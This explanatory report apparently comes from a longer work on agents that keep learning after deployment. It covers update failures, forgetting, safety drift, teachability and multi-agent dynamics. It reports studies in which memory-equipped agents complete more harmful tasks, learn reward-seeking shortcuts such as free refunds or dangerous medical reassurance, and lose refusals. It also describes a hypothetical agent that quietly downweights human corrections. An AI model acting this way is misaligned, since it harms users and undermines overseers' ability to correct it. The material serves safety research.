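Existing systems have such central points, including Apple's control over outside developers' adapters and the UNaIVERSE network's root server. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, describes a hypothetical malicious update that poisons the vision model on hundreds of identical factory devices around the world and nearly halts production. A security company has accidentally caused a much larger failure in real life.

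On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input value when it had only 20. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automated checks, and the company sent it to customers everywhere without trying it on a small group first. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many computers crashed again at each restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the failure hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

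These machines had different owners, did different jobs and were in different countries, but this didn't protect them because they all accepted files from the same source. Mac and Linux computers didn't crash because they ran different software, and Windows machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes also escaped. The resilience of a street of learning hubs is therefore better measured by the number of independent base models, operating systems and update services than by the number of owners.

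The case is weaker evidence about learning itself, because the Falcon software did not learn the fault and the computers did not pass it to one another, as agents might through updates or messages. A crash is also obvious immediately, while the backdoor in the test by Biswas and colleagues stayed nearly invisible for half the training run. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file within 78 minutes through the same channel that delivered it, so the failure does not show that central updates do more harm than good. A population of agents without such a channel would have no quick way to withdraw a bad lesson.

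CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases, in which a small group receives each file first. This works well for identical software, because a file that crashes one machine will probably crash others like it. It would work less well for agents that have each learned something different, since a new base model might work with the adapters in the trial group but not with those in other houses. Using several base models would limit the damage from any one of them, but hubs with different base models can't average their adapters.

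## How endless learning changes an agent's behaviour

An agent can also go wrong just by learning for a long time, even without an attacker, broken hardware or bad neighbours. One example is a program that read the web.

### A program that taught itself to read

In January 2010, a team at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which they meant to run forever. Every day it had to extract facts from web pages and then learn to extract them better. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The team gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

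NELL taught itself in a loop. It searched the web for examples it already knew and noted the phrases around them. If many known cities appear in the phrase "mayor of X", other words in that position are probably cities too. Other components mined lists and tables, classified names by their spelling, and inferred new facts from old ones (an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league). NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several proposed it with less confidence. It then retrained the components on all the facts it now held and started again.

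After 67 days, NELL had stored 242,453 beliefs, about 74% of them correct. Carlson and colleagues checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run, and the share that were correct fell from 90% to 71% to 57%. NELL was still adding beliefs almost as fast as before, so it added roughly 33,000 false ones in the last third.

Some of this decline was unavoidable, because the easiest facts came first. The rest came from mistakes that led NELL to make more mistakes. NELL had classified cookies as baked goods, and it found the phrase "cookies are enabled in" on pages about web browsers. From this it learned that anything "enabled in" something was a baked good, and proposed "persistent cookies" as another example. The spelling component gave the same classification, because it had learned that the names of baked goods often end in "cookies". NELL relied on its components to catch each other's errors.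 Two components that each err 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but these errors were not independent, because both components had learned from the same belief about cookies.

The damage was also uneven, which the overall average doesn't show. In samples of 25, accuracy stayed at 100% for record labels but fell from 40% to 20% to zero for card games, because NELL was reading casino spam. It accepted 2,472 new "card games" in the last third of the run.

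In that first version, NELL could never drop a belief once it had accepted one. People vetted only its inference rules, which took a few minutes per batch, and rejected 8% of them. Carlson and colleagues concluded that NELL needed more human help, and planned for 10 to 15 minutes a day. Rejecting the pattern "X are enabled in" takes a person only seconds and prevents a whole family of errors. Later versions could delete beliefs, and people sent in about 85,000 corrections over the first 802 rounds. NELL itself could check only whether its beliefs agreed with one another, not whether they were true. By late 2016 its most confident beliefs had become more accurate, though it still held with high confidence that "cloud layer" was a position in a sports team.

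Many of NELL's corrections came from visitors to its public website. An assistant that learns one family's habits has only that family to correct it, and few families will spend 15 minutes a day doing so.

### Losing old skills

NELL kept its facts in a database, where a new entry doesn't overwrite an old one. A neural network keeps everything it has learned in the same weights. If it trains on something new, it may abruptly lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

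Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that training a neural network on something new can make it forget what it learned before. As French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), they trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it on sums that add two. After a single pass through the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly, whereas people forget gradually. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

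This happens because old examples no longer contribute to the gradient, so nothing keeps the weights at values that fit those examples. Suppose that before the baby was born, the hub at number 8 learned to set the bedroom to 17 degrees, and that it now trains only on records with a target of 21. Its single weight θ moves to 21, and the 17 is lost. That's fine if the family has changed its mind for good, but not if it will want 17 again next year.

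A real network has many weights, and some matter little to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used this in a method called elastic weight consolidation. When a task ends, the method estimates how important each weight was to it. During the next task, training minimises

F_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i I_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where F_new is the loss on the new task, θ*_i is the old value of weight i, I_i is its importance, and λ sets how strongly to protect the past. For the bedroom, if λI/2 is 1, the result is 19 degrees. If the weight hardly mattered before and λI/2 is 0.1, the result is 20.6.

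Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. For each new task they shuffled the pixels in a different fixed way, so that every task was equally hard but needed a different solution. The network forgot the first task as it learned others with ordinary training, but with the penalty it learned the second task well and remembered the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

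Replaying stored examples of old tasks is a more direct remedy for forgetting, because McCloskey and Cohen's networks had no trouble when they learned old and new material together. Gori and Melacci's rules forbid this, but they might allow a variant that needs no archive, in which the network generates substitutes for old examples from its own weights and trains on those.

### Losing the ability to learn

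A network can also get worse at learning new things even if it remembers old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers tested each network only on the pair it had just studied, so forgetting earlier pairs could not affect the score. The best networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about the same as or worse than a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of model.

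The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, and the robot adapted worse each time with a standard learning algorithm. Even when the friction never changed, its performance peaked after about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

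Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and the rest had become more alike. The weights had grown steadily. Some popular techniques made the problem worse, including Adam, an optimiser that stores two extra numbers for each weight. Penalising large weights helped in many cases. Dohare and colleagues got the best results from continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the experiments ran.

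These were small networks trained from scratch, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. An adapter on a frozen, pre-trained model may behave differently. The device can also easily restore the ability to learn by discarding the adapter and training a new one on its stored records. If it has kept no records, it loses everything the old adapter had learned.

The remedies for these two problems have opposing effects. Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to weights to preserve old skills, while continual backpropagation resets some units so that the network can learn new ones.

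### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

A model also learns to refuse dangerous requests, and later learning can weaken that behaviour. This is safety drift, and it can happen without an attacker or harmful examples.

The clearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiments on experience memory, in which the model's weights never change. They tested agents built on seven models. Some agents had a fixed memory of notes from 812 harmless tasks on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. Others kept adding notes as they worked through 106 forum tasks. They then gave the agents 100 harmful browser tasks, such as creating fake identities, from a test called BrowserART. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for the five models that also had a control test.

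| Model | No notes | Fixed memory | Growing memory | Extra text of the same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 79 | 68 |

With the fixed memory, Claude carried out six more harmful tasks out of 100. That difference alone could be due to chance, but Zhao and colleagues also ran a second set of web tests and a test with dangerous household instructions, and the fixed memory raised the attack success rate in all 21 combinations of model and test.

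The last column tests whether any long prompt might distract a model from its safety training. In this control, the researchers replaced the notes with longer system instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. Attack success rates stayed within about three points of the baseline. The extra text was not completely neutral, because it spelled out the agent's instructions in more detail, which may have made some agents slightly more careful. In the household tests, attacks on Claude succeeded 26.8% of the time with the extra text, compared with 30.1% at baseline. The control still shows that length alone doesn't explain the rise.

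Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns from notes on completed tasks how to act, but never when to refrain. One of their household prompts is to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The retrieved notes contain advice to concentrate on the objects the task needs, to locate an object before using it, and not to worry about a few unnecessary steps. This advice isn't dangerous, but it only covers how to complete the task. Household agents that read seven or nine notes at a time behaved less safely than those that read one or three.

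Three annotators checked this explanation by examining cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these to the notes' instructions for acting. Some were general routines, such as opening a container and putting something in it, and others were steps that are harmless in one setting but dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. In the remaining cases, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly. Formatting accounted for at most 17% of cases on BrowserART, but 39% of Claude's cases in the household tests. An agent that avoids harm only because its output is malformed isn't safe, so part of the measured drift comes from the agent becoming more capable.

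Attack success rates rose early and then levelled off, and no model's rate returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the rate on the second set of web tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. That is a small change for so many steps, so the evidence fits an early jump better than a continuing rise.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would stay safer if they also remembered their refusals, by adding 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience. When the notes recorded how the agent had carried out those tasks, safety declined further. When they recorded refusals, alone or mixed with successes, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agent completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. For example, a hub that remembers refusing to unlock the door for a stranger may also refuse to unlock it for the retired teacher's daughter.

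These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a home hub would run a model closer to Qwen3-8B, the smallest in the study, which carried out 65% of the harmful browser tasks before it had learned anything.

### Misevolution

Changes to other parts of an agent can also cause safety drift. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean that an agent's own learning changes it in harmful ways that nobody intended. The paper examines changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

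In tests of agents that update their own weights, every model that had trained itself on coding problems of its own invention became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In two models trained this way for 200 steps and tested every ten steps, the share of safe responses drifted downwards throughout, and no single step accounted for the decline. Another model, which had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and started clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

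Memory could do more damage to an agent's safety. A coding agent built on a model with 480 billion weights at first refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. After it had spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and read its own notes on strategy, it refused 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model was far too large to fit on a phone, so the problem is not limited to small models.

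Drift through memory can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. A few rounds earlier, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned that refunds please people and began granting them freely. Ten questions is a small test, but a related experiment with seven leading models had a similar result. The researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback. Several of the models then took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent whose reassurances had been popular told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of these models ever took the shortcut without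 the memory.

Agents that write their own tools have a similar problem. An agent may write a program that unpacks archives, use it safely on an ordinary file, and later run it on an archive designed to overwrite the system's passwords. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of such cases on average. An agent can also become less safe by reorganising its work. One system learned to write three solutions to each coding problem and combine them, but the combining step gave more weight to the most detailed solution. For malicious requests, this was often the most harmful one, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

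*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) surveys 683 papers on this and related subjects. It argues that researchers should track how the role of a stored experience changes, instead of asking whether the experience was harmful when the agent stored it. For example, "The customer was happy with the refund" may be a true record of one event, but it becomes dangerous when the agent turns it into a rule and applies it to everybody. The paper also argues that an agent doesn't have permission to use an update everywhere just because it was useful once.

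### Remedies and their results

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the self-trained models with a short round of safety training. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level. The work on forgetting suggests that replay, which would mix safety examples into every round of learning, makes more sense. Because Shao and colleagues added safety training only after the damage had happened, their result is little evidence of how well replay would work.

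One mitigation for agents with a memory is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself. With this sentence added, the coding agent's attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% of cases to 51.4%. This is a good result for one extra sentence, but it recovers less than half of the safety the agent had lost.

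Freezing part of the model is easy, and any device that trains an adapter already does it, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Zhao and colleagues' agents drifted even with every weight frozen, and an adapter can change the output of every matrix it is attached to. The iPhone tests showed that freezing more layers reduces accuracy only slightly, but they didn't measure refusals, so they don't show which layers to freeze for safety.

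A device can also test each update before accepting it. It would keep a set of harmful and harmless requests, run the updated agent on them, and discard the update if the agent did worse. Shao and colleagues tried a simple check of this kind on tools from the internet. They hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of them. Telling it in the prompt to judge the project's safety first took almost no extra work and raised the refusal rate to 69%, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through.

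Testing for gradual drift is harder, because each change may be too small to notice. Distinguishing an attack success rate of 23% from one of 17% with reasonable confidence takes about 700 test requests per version, if each version gets a fresh set. The device must also compare each new version with the original one. If it compares each night's version only with the previous night's and tolerates a drop of one point, the agent can lose 30 points in a month without failing a test.

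If a test fails, the device can go back to a saved state. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists hooks for such a rollback among an agent's basic safeguards. A rollback would have suited the customer-service agent well, because its behaviour was fine at round 50 and a single event caused the problem. It suits slow drift less well, because the last safe version may be weeks old and the household would lose everything the agent had learned since. The agent may also drift again if it goes on learning from the same household in the same way. The survey by Chen and colleagues found few studies that check whether an agent stays repaired once it resumes learning, or whether the repair reached other notes that the agent had derived from the bad one. They point out that a recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because it means checking every place where the bad lesson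 could resurface, while one successful attempt is enough to prove that an attack works.

### Staying teachable

All these remedies assume that the agent still responds to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent able to change how it learns may stop responding. They call an agent teachable if, after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still take in new information from people, such as feedback or revised rules, and apply it beyond the particular case. In their view, a safe agent must behave well now and remain teachable later, but ordinary safety tests check only its current behaviour.

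They describe an agent that learns from two sources, its success at tasks and people's corrections. In symbols, each step might be

θ ← θ − η (a ∇F_task + b ∇F_correction)

If the agent can adjust a and b, and corrections tend to lower its score, then it can improve its own score by shrinking b, without resenting correction or planning to resist it. It still works well and passes tests, and the updates still run, but each correction changes it less than the last. An agent could also lose the ability to represent an idea such as consent, or adopt a rule for accepting changes that rejects those that would make it easier to correct.

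In a small supporting experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier within a fixed budget, then let it continue to 2.4 times that budget. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 91.5%. They then gave both versions the same set of corrections, which improved accuracy on similar new cases by 0.50 percentage points for the first version and 0.44 for the one that had trained longer. The spread around each figure was more than five times as large as the difference between them. The classifier also only trained for longer and did not modify its own learning rule. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument but is hardly evidence for it. The results on loss of plasticity are much stronger evidence that a learner can stop learning, though not that an agent would cause this itself.

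Wang and colleagues consider hard limits on what an agent may do necessary but not sufficient. They argue that such limits control only what the agent does now, and don't ensure that people can still teach it when circumstances, rules or goals change. This is their reply to critics who would say that hard limits are safer than relying on the agent's willingness to learn. They also distinguish their work from research on continual learning, which some would say already covers these problems. That research usually treats the learning method as fixed by people, while here the agent can alter it. They concede that staying flexible reduces performance somewhat, and compare this to keeping a braking distance.

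How far this applies to the hubs on the street depends on what they can change. A hub that trains an adapter by a fixed recipe can't shrink b, so it faces only ordinary loss of plasticity. A hub that chooses which notes to keep and retrieve can change more. Suppose the nurse tells her hub never to mention her shifts to the neighbours, and the hub saves this as a note. If the hub retrieves three of its thousands of notes for each request, it may soon stop retrieving her instruction, although nobody deleted it. Keeping corrections in a separate list that the hub always reads would prevent this.

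Wang and colleagues similarly propose reserving some weights, such as a few spare ranks in the adapter, for corrections alone. They also want every change to pass two gates, one for usefulness and one for teachability. To test teachability, the device would give a copy of the updated agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes. The agent must not be able to edit the gates, because it could then remove them. The gates must also check who is giving the corrections, since an agent that responds readily to correction will respond just as readily to a thief posing as its owner.

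### What fits on a phone

The table gives rough estimates of the resources each remedy would need, based on the iPhone measurements described earlier. The estimates are for a three-billion-weight model with an adapter of about 5 MB.

| Remedy | Extra memory or storage | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay 100 safety examples of 250 tokens, three passes | Under 1 MB | 3 kJ per training run, 5% of the battery |
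| Freeze the first 12 of 36 blocks | None | None; training is about a third faster |
| Elastic weight consolidation on the adapter | About 10 MB | Small, apart from estimating importance |
| Elastic weight consolidation on the whole model | About 12 GB | Not practical, because the phone has only 12 GB |
| Test an update on 700 requests of 400 tokens each, including answers | Under 2 MB, plus a way to grade the answers | At least 3.6 kJ, 7% of the battery |
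| Keep 30 nightly copies of the adapter | 150 MB | Almost none |
| Remind the agent that its notes are only references | None | Under half a joule per request |

Any phone that can train an adapter can also handle saved copies, frozen layers and the reminder. Replay is practical for someone with a long history, whose training run already uses nearly half the battery. For the median person in the iPhone study, whose training took only three minutes, training on the safety examples would take longer than training on their own records. A full test after every update would strain a phone, but a weekly test while it charges would be reasonable. A home hub is always plugged in, so it is limited more by memory than by power.

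Grading the answers is the hardest part to fit on a phone. For one of their main safety tests, Shao and colleagues used a grading model with 13 billion weights. Even at four bits per weight, it needs about 6.5 GB, which is more than iOS lets an app use. A phone could use a smaller, less reliable grader or send the answers to a server. The test requests contain nothing private, but the answers may reveal things the agent has learned about its owner's life.

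## Why agents that learn at the same time may not settle

Some problems arise only when several agents learn at once and each keeps adjusting to the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to reach it together, as when two cars each wait for the other to go first. Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where they should compete, for example to keep prices high. Miscoordination and conflict can result simply from how the agents learn, without any agent exploiting another.

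### A moving target

Guarantees for learning algorithms usually assume that the world follows fixed rules. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation and updates it after each result. Under modest conditions, a single agent learning this way will find the best policy. Its estimates combine many past trials, so they are useful only if an action still has the effect it had in those trials.

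Suppose the hub at number 3 learns that grocery deliveries arrive fastest at five o'clock. The other hubs learn the same thing, and five o'clock becomes the slowest time of the day. The first hub's records are accurate, but they date from before the other hubs changed their delivery times. This kind of change in the conditions an agent learns from is called non-stationarity. A household's habits also change, as when a baby starts sleeping through the night, but not in response to the hub's delivery times. Other hubs do respond to them, so each agent's learning changes the problem that the rest are trying to solve. Hammond and colleagues point out that Q-learning can then cycle and never converge. It also becomes harder for an agent to tell which actions worked. If the groceries come late, the hub can't easily know whether it chose a bad time or the other hubs changed theirs.

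### Two agents and one product

The simplest example has two numbers, x and y. One agent changes x to make the product xy smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. If both numbers are zero, neither agent can gain by changing its own, so this is the equilibrium. Both agents follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1:

x_new = x − 0.1y

y_new = y + 0.1x

If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, they move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). The squared distance from the equilibrium after each step is

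(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 (x² + y²)

so the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about half a percent. After 100 steps it is about 1.64 times what it was, and after 1,000 steps about 145 times. Each step is at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium, so the agents circle round it and spiral outwards. Yet each agent is doing exactly what would improve its result if the other stood still.

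*A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the agents spiral outward at any learning rate. A lower rate weakens the spiral. At a rate of 0.01, the agents need 1,000 steps to go as far round the circle as they went in 100, but their distance from the equilibrium grows by only 5%.

Taking turns works better. If the second agent sees the new x before it changes y, the distance stays within about 5% of its starting value, although the agents still circle forever. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that the numbers stay bounded when agents take turns, and that their average over time approaches the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends this to games in which each player chooses among a fixed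 set of actions and one player's gain is the other's loss. If the equilibrium gives every action a nonzero probability, the error of the average falls in proportion to 1/T over T steps. With simultaneous updates, it appears to fall only in proportion to 1/√T, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps rather than ten times as many.

Optimistic updates can bring the agents all the way to the equilibrium. Each agent assumes that the other will go on moving as it just did, and corrects for this in advance:

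x_new = x − 0.1 (2y − y_previous)

The other agent does the same with x. After 100 steps, the distance has shrunk to about 0.6 of its starting value. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) proved that the distance shrinks exponentially in every game of this kind between two opponents, given a suitable step size. The proof assumes that both agents use the optimistic rule, which may not hold on a street with hubs from several manufacturers.

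### Which games settle

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Players that learn don't always reach one, though economists long argued that they would. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players cycle without ever reaching the equilibrium if they use fictitious play, a rule in which each player chooses the best response to what the others have done so far. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), many other learning rules lead to the same cycle.

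Agents can keep cycling even when each one learns well. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each agent's regret, which is how much worse it did on average than it would have done with the best single action in hindsight, falls quickly towards zero. But if the game has an equilibrium in which the agents play every action with some probability, they keep returning to near where they started, even if each uses a different rule from the family. The paper proves this for learning in continuous time. When agents learn in separate steps, as in the xy example, they can spiral outwards.

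*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning rule converges to the equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that this result relies on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and on a strict definition of convergence. Without these, some rules always converge. The simplest is to pick an equilibrium and head straight for it, but computer scientists believe that finding one is intractable in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has steps that are too hard to compute.

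Results showing that learning settles mostly cover special classes of games. These include two-player games in which one player has only two actions, and two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed, though in the latter often only the players' average behavior over time converges. The most useful class for a street of hubs is potential games, in which a single quantity falls whenever any player improves its own position, so a series of improvements can't return to where it started.

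In some games, learning agents are less likely to settle when there are more of them. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studied players who learn from experience in games with random payoffs. As the number of players grew, the range of conditions under which they settled on a single outcome shrank towards zero. When interests conflicted and players had long memories, their behaviour was often chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start led to completely different histories. In one game with three players and 20 actions each, the probability of a given action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

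On the other hand, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that a simple learning rule finds an equilibrium without random choices in nearly all games that have one, provided there are enough players. The two results are compatible because they use different learning rules and different kinds of large games. Sanders and colleagues gave each player many actions, while the later proof needs many more players than actions. The number of agents alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a street will settle. The outcome also depends on how many options the agents have, how they learn, and their payoffs, which are not random in practice.

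### Everyone picks the same hour

Suppose each of the twelve households has an electric car that needs an hour's charging a night at 11 kW, and electricity is cheapest at three in the morning. Each hub learns to charge at three, which would be sensible if the others didn't do the same. The cars then draw 132 kW in that hour and nothing for the rest of the night. If the charging were spread evenly over six hours, they would draw 22 kW.

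If an hour becomes more expensive as more cars use it, the hubs have a reason to spread out. This is a congestion game, and congestion games are potential games, so it should be one of the easy cases. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, showed that it can still go wrong when many agents all correct the same mistake at once. They studied drivers choosing between two roads, but the mathematics is the same for two charging hours. If x is the share of a town's cars that charge at two o'clock and the rest charge at three, the share on the next night is

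x_new = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − ½)))

Here e is about 2.718, and a is larger when there are more cars or when they learn faster. At equilibrium half the cars use each hour. The table starts with 60% of the cars at two o'clock and shows the percentage at that hour each night for slow learning (a = 2), fast learning (a = 12), and fast learning in which half the hubs update one night and the other half the next.

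| Night | Slow learning | Fast learning | Fast learning, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 55 | 31 | 46 |
| 3 | 53 | 81 | 51 |
| 4 | 51 | 9 | 50 |
| 5 | 51 | 93 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 7 | 50 |

When the cars learn fast, the share of them in each hour ends up alternating between about 93% and 7% forever. The average over many nights is 50%, which is exactly the equilibrium, so a grid operator who looked only at averages would see nothing wrong. But a typical car shares its hour with 87% of the town's cars instead of half.

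In this example, the equilibrium becomes unstable once a exceeds 8. If the two hours are unequal, so that the equilibrium isn't an even split, a large enough value of a leads to chaos. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends these results to a wide family of learning rules. It also reports games in which agents settle at a stable equilibrium from some starting points and behave chaotically from others, so one successful trial doesn't show that a system is safe.

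Evidence from energy research is more encouraging, but few simulations have let demand affect prices. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of electric cars that respond to prices, and almost all of them found a new peak in demand. However, 34 of the 38 simulations fixed prices in advance, so a rush to the cheapest hour didn't raise its price. Hirth simulated 100 German households on one local grid, half of them with cars that charged at the best times. Even after adjusting for the extra electricity the cars used, the peak rose by 260% with fixed prices, but by only 5% when prices responded to demand.

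The simulated cars didn't have to learn, though. Hirth calculated the equilibrium directly, assuming that households know future prices and that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers will respond. Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that retailers don't yet make such predictions. The result shows that a harmless equilibrium exists, but cars that learn may not reach it, just as the fast learners never reach the 50% split in the table. National prices also can't prevent a peak on a single street where every household has an electric car, because the street's twelve cars hardly affect those prices. Hirth found that new peaks can still appear where electric cars are concentrated.

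Slower learning would help, but how slow it must be depends on how many others are learning. If six times as many cars join, learning that used to be slow acts like the fast learning in the table, even though no hub has changed its settings. Gradually slowing every agent's learning isn't a complete solution either, because the instability persists if the population keeps growing, as Chotibut and colleagues show. Slow learning also makes it harder for an assistant to adapt to a new baby this week, as promised.

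Staggered updates keep the learning fast, and hubs could approximate them without a coordinator by each updating on randomly chosen nights, though somebody would have to persuade every manufacturer to build this in. For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might require staggered updates, limit the size and frequency of updates, or cap how many agents may interact. Regulators could also require agents to pause or return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses some threshold. A similar pause interrupted trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later research, trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

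### Ten learning cars on two roads

Traffic simulations show the same problem with standard learning algorithms. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated 22 drivers who each chose between a short road and a long one every day. At first all the drivers were human, and they settled on the short road, with an average trip of 53.1 seconds. When the researchers replaced one driver with a self-driving car that learned from its own travel times, the car quickly began taking the short road too.

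They then replaced ten drivers with learning cars and tried seven learning algorithms. Five hadn't found the solution after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of commuting, and the cars were still choosing almost at random. The remaining human drivers' trips took 25 to 35% longer than before. The other two algorithms found the solution, but took thousands of days. Some algorithms had trouble with as few as three to five learning cars.

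When the researchers let human drivers adapt too, as they do in reality, the two successful algorithms still settled, but on a worse pattern, and human trips rose to 74 and 78 seconds. This is a toy network, and a manufacturer would train its cars in a simulator before putting them on real roads, though Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator yet models human route choice well enough. *RouteRL* (2025) presents the software behind these simulations and reports that self-driving cars can also lengthen human drivers' trips on a model of Cologne's road network.

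Agents can also settle on a pattern that is bad for everybody. Suppose each trip on a road takes one minute for every car on it. The eleventh car to join spends 11 minutes on the road and adds a minute to each of the other ten trips. It adds 21 minutes to the total travel time but counts only its own 11. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) addresses this by including the delay to others in each car's reward. The designers must then estimate how much each car delays the others, which a car can't measure from its own trips.

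### What central training could add

A central trainer could collect this information. In the usual arrangement, called central training with decentralised execution, the training program uses every agent's observations and actions, but each agent learns a policy that needs only its own observations, so the agents can act separately after training. During training, the program can separate the effect of a car's own choice on a slow trip from the effect of nine others changing theirs, so a change in the other agents no longer looks like an unexplained change in the world.

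Hubs that learn separately lose this advantage. Federated learning doesn't restore it, because a server that averages the hubs' updates has no record of which actions they took at the same moment. To collect this information, a trainer would need records of when each household charges its car and expects its groceries, the kind of data that on-device learning is supposed to keep private. Psarou and colleagues raise the same concern about travellers' destinations.

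Training with central information doesn't guarantee success, however. In the traffic study, one of the four algorithms that trained centrally found the solution, as did one of the three that trained each car separately. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten cars on two roads have 1,024 possible joint choices, but twelve hubs that each choose one of 24 hours have about 3.7 × 10¹⁶, which is too many for a trainer to try. The arrangement also assumes that training ends. If the agents keep learning separately in people's homes, each must again adapt to others that are changing.

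### Conventions that nobody chose

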